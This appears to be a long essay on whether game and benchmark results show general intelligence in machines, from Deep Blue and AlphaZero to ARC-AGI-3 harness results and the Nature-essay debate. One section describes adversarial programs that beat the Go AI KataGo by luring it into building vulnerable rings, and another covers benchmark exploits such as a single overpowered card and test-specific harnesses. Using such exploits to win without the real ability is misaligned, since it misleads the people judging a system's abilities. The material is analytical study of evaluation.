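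Machines already make some choices of this kind on a small scale. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August and its unexpected progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros in question lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. Part of being a good researcher is noticing when a related problem is more promising than the original one, although in this case someone had told Claude which general area to explore.

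The claim that machines can only reproduce what people have already done is therefore false, as is Lovelace's version, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. The claim that machines can't change a space of ideas has lost most of its support, though mathematicians need time to digest the proofs. The best-supported remaining claim is that machines are worse than experienced people at deciding which problems deserve the effort. Many jobs require little of this judgment, because a manager or a customer decides what needs doing. But a machine that could do the full range of human work would have to choose problems about as well as the people who are good at it. That would mean agreeing with other experts roughly three times in four, by Baig and colleagues' estimate.

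## What winning at games shows about general intelligence

The rules of chess fix the goal, the legal moves and who has won. A player therefore never has to decide which problem deserves the effort, and a program can play as many practice games as its owner will pay for. This makes games among the easiest places for a machine to excel, and sceptics are right that a champion program may be good for nothing else. But some newer games hide their rules and test how quickly a player works them out, so success at those is stronger evidence of general intelligence.

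### Why people took chess as a test

When computers were new, chess seemed like the purest form of thinking. The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 that if a machine played it well, we would have to either admit that machines could think or narrow what we mean by thinking. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built such a machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

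The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. To play chess at the highest level, people have to plan, remember, concentrate and judge.
2. The same abilities help them with many other tasks.
3. So a machine that plays at the highest level must have these abilities, and will be good at many other tasks too.

Step 3 follows only if the machine plays in the way people do. Even among people, skill at a game is a weaker sign of general intelligence than one might expect. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2016 and found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and the ability to reason about new problems. On that figure, differences in reasoning account for only about 6% of the differences in chess skill.

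### How Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero played

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces its basic design to a 1952 paper by Turing and describes its two parts: a search function that looks ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function that scores how good each position is.

Suppose a chess program has a choice of two moves. After the first, the opponent's possible replies lead to positions worth +5 or −3 to the program. After the second, they lead to +1 or +2. The program scores each move by the opponent's most damaging reply, so the first scores −3 and the second +1, and it plays the second. Deep Blue searched about 126 million positions a second this way, on hundreds of chips that its engineers had designed for chess. Its evaluation function scored positions using some 8,000 features,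 such as how exposed the king was.

None of this helped with anything else. Deep Blue could not have played noughts and crosses until somebody wrote it a new program.

Deep Blue would also have been hopeless at Go, in which players take turns placing stones on a large grid and try to surround territory. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means considering up to 1.8 billion positions, which Deep Blue could have done in 15 seconds. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, which gives up to 244 trillion positions and would have taken Deep Blue more than three weeks. Programs can skip many of these positions, but they still need to judge the ones they reach. Judging a position is hard in Go because the stones are all alike and the value of each depends on the pattern around it.

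AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, dealt with both problems by learning. One neural network learned from about 160,000 games by strong players which moves they were likely to make, so the program could concentrate on promising ones. Another learned from games AlphaGo played against itself to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo combined the two in a search that sampled possible continuations instead of trying them all. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Plaat recalls that experts had thought this was at least ten years away.

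The most famous moment was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes as creative and baffling to human experts. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a person playing there at about 1 in 10,000, but its search showed that the move was good. This was exploration in Boden's terms, because AlphaGo found something people had overlooked in a space they had studied for thousands of years. Professionals have since learned from the move, but AlphaGo could not have explained it to them, or played on a board of a different size without more training.

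AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, did without human games. It began with the rules and a network that chose moves more or less at random, and improved by repeating a cycle:

1. The network suggests moves, and a search looks ahead to check them. The search usually finds something a little better than the network's first choice.
2. The program plays a game against itself in this way.
3. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the moves the search chose, and who won.
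4. The improved network guides the next search.

AlphaZero's search finds slightly better moves than its neural network would choose alone, and the network learns to imitate them. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. In a match of 1,000 games it won 155, lost six and drew the rest, although it examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. The same method also produced champion programs for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

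| Program | What people gave it | What it needed before it could play another board game |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules, chess knowledge, chess chips | A new program and mostly new hardware |
| AlphaGo | Rules, records of human games | New records and new training |
| AlphaZero | Rules | New training from scratch |

### The first-step fallacy

After the match with Lee, audiences asked Plaat and other researchers whether computers had finally become intelligent. One mistake behind such questions is what Dreyfus, borrowing a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called the "first-step fallacy". The fallacy is to treat an early success as the first step towards a distant goal, without any reason to think that more steps of the same kind will get there. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing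 on the moon.

Dreyfus was a poor judge of chess programs. In the mid-1960s he pointed out how badly they played, and in 1967 one from MIT beat him. But the fallacy is real, and Deep Blue illustrates it. Making the program search faster or adding more knowledge about exposed kings would not have brought it any closer to holding a conversation.

Calling an argument a fallacy only removes a bad reason for expecting success. It doesn't show that the first step leads nowhere. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and longer flights came from improving the same kind of machine. A better test is how much engineers would have to change before the system could do the next task. They would have had to change nearly everything in Deep Blue, but little more than the rules in AlphaZero, as long as the next task was another board game.

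### How a weak player beats a champion

A program can also be narrower than its results suggest, even within its own game. Like AlphaZero, the Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, and it is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

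The attacker doesn't play Go well, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo keeps playing as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo.

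Beginners at Go learn early that a group of stones dies when the opponent surrounds it and it has no safe space inside. KataGo seems to have learned something that works as well as this principle in the positions it usually meets, but fails for groups that form large rings. It played at a superhuman level despite this weakness, which millions of games against itself had not exposed because neither side ever tried to exploit it.

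In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested whether the attack exploited just one bug that more practice would fix. They tried three defences, including training on examples of the attack and using a different type of network. The defences helped against the old attack, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defended programs.

People have blind spots too. An attacker trained against an unchanging copy of Lee Sedol might well find a way to fool him, but nobody has been able to run that test. The more telling difference is that a professional who lost to a ring would see why and watch for rings in the next game, whereas KataGo keeps losing to the same trick until someone retrains it.

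### A method that learned three games

People impressed by AlphaZero usually cited its generality, which is a better argument than its victories alone. Its method contained almost nothing about any particular game, yet it reached the top in three. Deep Blue's knowledge came from people, so its victory could be evidence of how clever its engineers were. Plaat describes the history of game programs as a move from methods that depend on a problem's structure to ones that learn for themselves, and so towards "somewhat more general intelligence".

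This is fair as a claim about the method, but the trained programs were as narrow as ever. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that had mastered chess couldn't play a legal game of shogi. A general method for producing specialists is still less than a program with general abilities.

AlphaZero's method also needed a perfect simulation of the game, a clear winner and many millions of attempts, none of which is available in nursing or legal work. DeepMind relaxed the first requirement in 2019 with MuZero, which learned for itself to predict what its moves would lead to and also mastered dozens of old video games. Similar methods have since helped machines prove theorems, with a proof checker verifying the results. So AlphaZero did turn out to be some evidence of later progress, at least for tasks where a computer can check the result.

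Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says that language models playing chess rely on pattern recognition to narrow the choice of moves, as people do, whereas Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second. Language models play much worse than Stockfish, but one that plays passable chess can also do many other things, such as translate a letter or find the fault in a program. Whether playing chess well is a sign of general intelligence depends on what else the player can do, so its other abilities have to be tested too.

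### Adding up scores over every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way of doing that in 2007. Their measure takes every environment that a computer could simulate, finds how well the agent does in each, and adds up the results:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected score in it, between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

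A toy version with six environments shows how this affects a champion. The example below compares a specialist that is perfect at a Go-like game and useless elsewhere with a generalist that is mediocre at everything.

| Environment | Length in bits | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.3 |
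| D | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.3 |
| E | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Go-like game | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.001** | **0.29** |

The mediocre generalist's intelligence score is about 300 times the champion's. Describing the real rules of Go would take far more than ten bits, so playing Go perfectly would add even less to a player's score.

The measure captures the idea that intelligence is about range, but nobody can use it as it stands. No program can calculate $K$ for every environment, and the weights depend on the choice of programming language. The weights are also wrong for judging human-level machine intelligence, which concerns the tasks that people do. Most of the weight falls on tiny puzzles that no one has ever wanted to solve. Treating a patient is much more complicated than playing Go, so skill at medicine would add almost nothing to an agent's total.

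### How fast a newcomer learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, objected to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough data or enough built-in knowledge, so the skill tells us little about the intelligence of the system. What matters is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Much simplified, his measure is an average over tasks:

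$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}} .$$

By this standard, AlphaZero learned slowly. It played about 44 million training games of chess. Someone who played ten games a day for 70 years would play about 255,000, so AlphaZero's training took more than 170 such lifetimes of games. A talented teenager can become a grandmaster after playing a small fraction of the games in one such lifetime.

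Legg and Hutter's measure would give the top score to an agent that already knew how to do everything, whereas Chollet's would depend on how the agent learned. Such an agent would do very well for most practical purposes. But no one can prepare a machine for every task in advance, because people keep inventing new ones, and a new employee doesn't get 44 million attempts to learn a task. The ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks is part of general intelligence, and Chollet's measure directly targets it.

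However, experience is hard to measure. A language model may learn a card game from one page of rules, but only after reading a large part of the internet, and a person who learns it from the same page has had years of schooling. Unfamiliar games partly solve this problem, because neither the model nor the person will have read how to win a game that is new enough.

### A hundred games from the app stores

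In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) agree that a test should cover many games, but they want it to use games that people make for each other and enjoy. They had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam, and people then played and corrected these versions. The 106 participants each played ten of the games, for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played all 100.

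The models were too slow to play in real time, so each game paused every second while the model looked at recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its next moves. Even with this help, the best model scored 8.5% of the human median. All the models needed at least 12 times as long as people did. They struggled most with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game worked.

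The 8.5% is a geometric mean, so very low scores reduce it sharply. Ying and colleagues set the human median at 100 for each game and counted any score below 1 as 1. A model that matched the median person on half the games and failed completely on the other half would get √(100 × 1) = 10, whereas an ordinary average would give about 50. In the actual results, the models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games, scored 10% to 30% of the human median on most of the others, and beat the median person at a few easy ones.

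Slow reactions don't explain much of this, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. But the seven models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are now several generations old, and scores on other unfamiliar games have changed a lot since.

The research group Epoch AI uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, to test whether models improve with practice. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model gets the rulebook and plays the opening part of the game ten times, taking notes, and only the better of its last two attempts counts. In early experiments, Epoch AI found very little sign that models learned from repeated play, and the models achieved far fewer objectives than an expert, who achieved 20 out of 21. Since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the best models have on average beaten the median of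 the people Epoch AI tested, and they occasionally match the best person.

Part of Astra's first jump came from one card that let a player avoid most of the game's difficulties. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI banned the card and now reports scores without it, because it wanted to measure learning in general rather than the discovery of "one weird trick". It also compares how models do with ten attempts and with two. In July, the extra practice made no difference or hurt performance. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives with the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models were achieving two or three more.

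### Games without instructions

Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. Unlike Earthborne Rangers, which comes with a rulebook, it has "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out by trial and error what the keys do and what counts as winning, and then use that knowledge on harder levels.

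The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games designed without words, numbers or familiar symbols, so that players could rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The designers also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who had never seen the game. For each level, it takes the human number of actions, divides it by the AI's, and squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25% for that level, not 50%. Later levels count for more. Here is an invented game with five levels:

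| Level | Human baseline (actions) | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3/15 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4/15 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 40 | Did not finish | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |

The AI finished four levels out of five and gets about 37%. The final score is the average over all the games.

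The baseline was originally the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers switched to the median because an unlucky early choice could rule out a fast solution in at least one level, so comparing everyone with a near-record run partly measured luck. If the second-best person had finished level 2 above in 8 actions, the AI's 24 would have earned 11%. The organisers also let the score for a single level go up to 115%, so that a fast level can make up for a slow one. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

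ARC Prize's score of 100% for humans means that at least two people solved each game. In the results for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of 14 solved one of the hardest. The median for each level also leaves out people who never completed it. So an AI that scored 100% would be doing much better than a typical person.

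### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, 0.5%. A model that matched the human baseline on only the first level of every five-level game would have scored 6.7%, so the leading models did poorly even on levels the designers meant as tutorials.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why the next models did no better. They often identified what a key did but not what it was for. They also treated new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 played one as if it were Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, when the player was supposed to combine keys. In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The theory happened to work on that level but ruined its play on the next. The organisers could detect that the model had won the first level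 without understanding the game only because they read its reasoning as well as its score.

By July the best official score was 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects the model to the game) and 99.9% with another.

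ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down and loses the rest of its reasoning. The other harness, a provider adapter, uses the memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had complained about this difference in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in official testing, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

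The provider's harness seems closer to equal conditions for a comparison with people. The human testers kept their memories, and someone who forgot everything after each move except a few notes would also play badly. The provider's harness also contains no advice about the games. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that it can compare companies like for like, and it believes that a future general intelligence should manage even with that harness.

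Before the launch, however, researchers at Duke University designed a harness with these games in mind, after seeing three of the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game but stayed at 0% on a different one. Some of the intelligence behind the high score was the researchers' own, much as it was with Deep Blue.

With the provider's harness and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need much more exploration than people, and admits that it was wrong. Astra's notes suggest that it succeeded largely by working out the rules rather than by trying moves until one worked. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where things were, what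 the controls did and which steps it planned to take.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of its 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game. Astra was therefore a more efficient learner than people in terms of moves but far less efficient in terms of money, though computing prices tend to fall and wages don't.

Later models have gone slightly further. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), an article from a Brazilian technology site, reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100%, though its users were complaining of faults. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores that the organisers released on 4 December:

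| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### Why the organisers don't call it general intelligence

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but not artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says it made clear at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Its reason is that the games are small and closed. In the games, unlike on a nurse's shift, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, nothing changes while the player is thinking, and each level has a definite solution.

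The worry that the organisers are moving the goalposts has some merit, since the test was meant to show the public how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, and they are already working on a successor. But replacing a test that machines have passed is reasonable as long as people also give the machines credit for passing it. Astra did what the critics of chess programs had asked for by learning dozens of games that it had never seen, without instructions and in fewer moves than most people need.

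A less flattering explanation is that the models had practised on similar games. Between March and September, developers could study the 25 public games and could have trained their models on thousands like them. Something like this probably happened with the earlier ARC tests. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, given a grid of bare numbers, correctly referred to the colours used in ARC puzzles without being told them. The organisers tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games quite different from the public ones. Astra also did unusually well at Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game with almost no pictures to interpret, and practice on coloured grids would hardly explain that.

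Specialised systems can do well on the test too. In the ARC Prize competition, entrants build systems for this one purpose and run them with limited computing power. Faisal reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same with the standard harness, though the comparison is rough because the competition uses a separate set of private games. Because a narrow system can score 70%, that score is weak evidence of general intelligence in a system built for the test. It is stronger evidence in a model that its developer also sells for writing, programming and research.

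The games don't test whether a machine can judge which goals are worth pursuing. ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal of each game, but somebody has chosen one, and finding it is always worthwhile. A research proposal may not be worth pursuing, and GPT-6.2 Astra was bad at choosing between proposals. The next test, ARC-AGI-4, which the organisers hope to launch early in 2027, will require machines to come up with new ideas instead of working out someone else's rules.

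## What would count as evidence either way

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 means less for a system built for that test because of a general rule: a result supports a hypothesis only if the result is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two chances, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the support is:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result, if the hypothesis is true})}{P(\text{result, if it is false})} .$$

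Suppose someone thinks a machine is as likely as not to have general intelligence, so that the odds start at 1 to 1. The chances in this table are only illustrative:

| Result | Chance if the machine has general intelligence | Chance if it doesn't | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins at one familiar game | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 to 8 | 53% |
| Loses at it | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
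| Succeeds on many unfamiliar tasks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Fails at them | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

A machine's win at a game is hardly evidence of human-level intelligence, because developers can train a narrow system to win. A loss would be more informative, since most machines built for the game would have won. Success on many unfamiliar tasks would be strong evidence of human-level intelligence, because a narrow system would seldom achieve it.

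The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1 to 99 would reach only 1 to 11, or about 8%, after the same success on unfamiliar tasks. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from an experiment is and still reach different conclusions about the machine.

Several weak results can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Ten independent wins, each with a ratio of 9 to 8, would multiply to about 3.2 and raise a probability from 50% to 76%. But if the machine wins because its developers trained it on games of that kind, the tenth win adds almost nothing to the first nine. Researchers often test language models on a set of benchmarks and treat the results as evidence about general intelligence, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes. If twenty of those benchmarks are exams that all reward a good memory for textbooks, their results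 are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

### Eggless cakes

A single system with human-level intelligence but without X would refute the claim that human-level intelligence requires X. If systems without X fall short of human-level intelligence, that supports the claim only weakly, because they may have failed for some other reason.

One machine that reached human level without a body would refute the claim that human-level intelligence requires one. Many failures by machines without bodies would be much weaker evidence, because the machines could all lack something else they need. Suppose one such machine fails. If a body is required, the failure was certain. If it isn't, the failure might still have had a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which raises the probability that a body is required from 50% to about 53%, no further than the win at a familiar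 game did.

To test whether a system needs a body, caring or innovation, researchers can build two systems that differ only in that feature and give them the same tasks. If the system with the feature keeps succeeding where the other fails, that is good evidence that this design needs it. Another design might manage with a substitute.

A refutation can also be hard to establish in practice, because critics can deny that the machine is at human level or that it lacks X. Someone who thinks intelligence needs a body might reply that a language model depended on the bodies of the people who wrote its training text. But then the requirement is only that somebody had a body, which is a much weaker claim and no obstacle to building more such machines. A refutation also has to fit the sense of "requires" in question. Hawking's case, for example, bears only on the constitutive sense.

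However, we can get some evidence before anyone builds a machine that can do everything a person can. The systems behind the proofs of 2026 had no bodies or bodily needs, so proving hard theorems requires neither.

### Claims that no result could touch

Some people define intelligence to include the thing they say it needs, as Efimov and colleagues do with physical tasks. Their claim is then true by definition, so no experiment with a machine can count for or against it.

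We can test whether a claim is of this kind by asking its supporter what a machine without X would have to do to change their mind. If nothing would, the disagreement is about a word. The word may still matter to them for a good reason, such as a worry about which beings deserve moral consideration, but then it would be better to argue about that directly.

Enthusiasts can make the same mistake. If they define general intelligence as high scores on a list of tests, any machine that gets those scores has it by definition. Money can also depend on the definition. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft had certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a panel of experts was to verify any announcement that it had. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel would decide.

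The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) suggests the question has no single answer, because human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities". AI may have it in one sense and not in another. This is a good reason to test abilities separately, as long as testers say beforehand which ones they mean.

### The horse that could do sums

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 judged the ability genuine, and Hans could answer even when his trainer was away. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. He was using small changes in the questioner's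 expression to know when to stop tapping.

Pfungst's controls made a horse that couldn't add much less likely to pass. Other controls make a competent subject more likely to pass, by removing obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Both kinds widen the gap between the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

Experiments can still mislead psychologists. In 2007 researchers showed babies a puppet struggling up a hill, with one character helping it and another pushing it down. The babies mostly reached for the helper, which suggested that they preferred kindness. But the climber bounced when it reached the top, and in 2012 another team found that babies chose whichever character appeared with the bouncing. One of the original researchers disputed this in 2015. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks tests of AI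 need this sort of persistent doubt and rarely get it.

The most basic control when testing a language model is to use questions it has not seen, because it may have read the same question during training, or one so similar that it can adapt the answer. Testers write new questions or keep old ones secret. Even then, a good result is evidence only about tasks similar to those tested. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that success on one range of tasks doesn't establish generality over every possible range. That isn't a serious problem for claims of human-level intelligence, since no person would be good at every possible task either.

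Testers can also reword a question so that a memorised answer no longer fits. In one kind of puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change ijkl the same way, to ijkm. Mitchell and Martha Lewis invented alphabets with some letters out of order. If d and m swapped places, for instance, the right answer would be ijkd. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

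Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had found that models did well on the original puzzles, replied that this failure doesn't prove the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. As *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reports, they argued that the new puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet. Language models of the time were bad at counting, whereas people could look back at the alphabet on the page. Letting a model count with a small computer program could settle the matter, because if its score recovered, it had understood the analogy all along.

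Unequal test conditions can distort a comparison between people and machines. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When given a prompt with a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. Time to think also matters, since the same model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out its reasoning.

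The inequality can also favour the machine. A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) notes that AI has far more data, memory and energy than any person, and suggests comparing it with a human who uses as much energy and space. Otherwise, the commenter says, we are firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. This objection is fair if the question is how efficient the machine is, but the energy it uses is irrelevant to whether it can do the work.

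The remaining control is to study how the machine gets its answers. Mitchell's group gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, simple coloured-grid puzzles, each based on one idea, such as inside and outside, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models answered correctly, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. A correct answer from a person was therefore better evidence of the intended idea than one from a model. However, neither people nor models always state the rule they used.

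Looking inside a network can also reveal an ability that its test score doesn't show. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned a general method while it still had memorised answers, which interfered with the method on new sums. Its test score reflected the method only after further training had removed the memorised answers.

### Too generous and too strict

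A frightened monkey can look as if it is smiling, and people who call it happy are reading its face as if it were human. People who take a chatbot's fluent sympathy as proof of feeling may be making the same mistake.

The opposite mistake is to hold a machine to a standard specific to humans, or one that humans don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own. For example, someone might expect near-perfect grammar from a model before crediting it with knowing the rules, but excuse people's errors as slips of the tongue.

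Millière and Rathkopf also argue that a machine can be competent without working as we do. If it has a general method for addition, it can add, even if no person uses that method. A machine with only a huge table of memorised sums can't add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. The useful question is therefore what range of problems a mechanism can handle, and its resemblance to ours is poor evidence of that.

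### The argument in *Nature*

In their February 2026 *Nature* essay, Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of ability, and that clear cases, such as people, show how much is enough. We infer that other people understand from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way. They write, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates."

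This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the facts if it were true. If a system can hold a conversation, solve physics problems and write a decent story, general ability may explain this better than a separate trick for each. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they propose:

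- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues argued that the leading models had already reached the first two levels. In a 2025 experiment at their university, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues argued that general intelligence doesn't require the superhuman level, because hardly any people reach it. Since their essay appeared, machines have come closer to that level by producing proofs that surprised leading mathematicians.

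They also argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They imagine an Oracle of Delphi that answers every question accurately but speaks only when asked. They say it would be intelligent even though it never set itself a goal. Will Conner objects at Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and adapting to pursue them, and that the essay dismisses this idea without much argument.

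The oracle example shows that something can be highly intelligent and still wait to be asked a question. But it doesn't show whether the oracle can judge goals. Someone could ask it what a laboratory should work on for the next five years, and if its answers were consistently poor, it would lack an ability that good scientists have. Researchers can test that ability without letting a machine choose its own projects.

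### Objections from behaviour

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make three main objections. They say the essay replaces the original meaning of artificial general intelligence, which was flexible and reliable competence in new situations, with success on tests. They also say that such success is poor evidence of coping with novelty, because developers train models on the tests themselves or on close imitations, and that different processes can produce the same behaviour.

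Their best example of the last point compares how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models gave confident answers. That difference matters to anyone relying on the models, but it is a difference in behaviour, and the researchers found it by looking at confidence as well as verdicts. The example therefore supports testing behaviour more thoroughly rather than giving up on it as evidence.

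The philosopher of law Brian Leiter writes on his blog that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges because judges have reasons that they don't write down. Here too, comparing the decisions shows that the models are missing something.

Some of the other evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues soon became outdated. They wrote in February that models struggle with long tasks, and that the solutions to Erdős's problems mostly recombined known techniques. By the autumn, agents were finishing jobs that take a programmer a day, and a model had found a faster way to multiply that most specialists had thought impossible. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That was a forecast, and productivity depends on how fast firms reorganise their work as well as on how clever the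 machines are.

A popular version of the objection about novelty is that language models can only interpolate, that is, fill in gaps between examples they have seen. The proofs of 2026 count heavily against the view of one commenter at Leiter Reports, who saw no reason to expect language models ever to produce original proofs. Another commenter replies that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples was never clear. A text has so many features that nearly every new one differs from all earlier texts in some way, so almost anything a model does with it could count as going beyond the examples.

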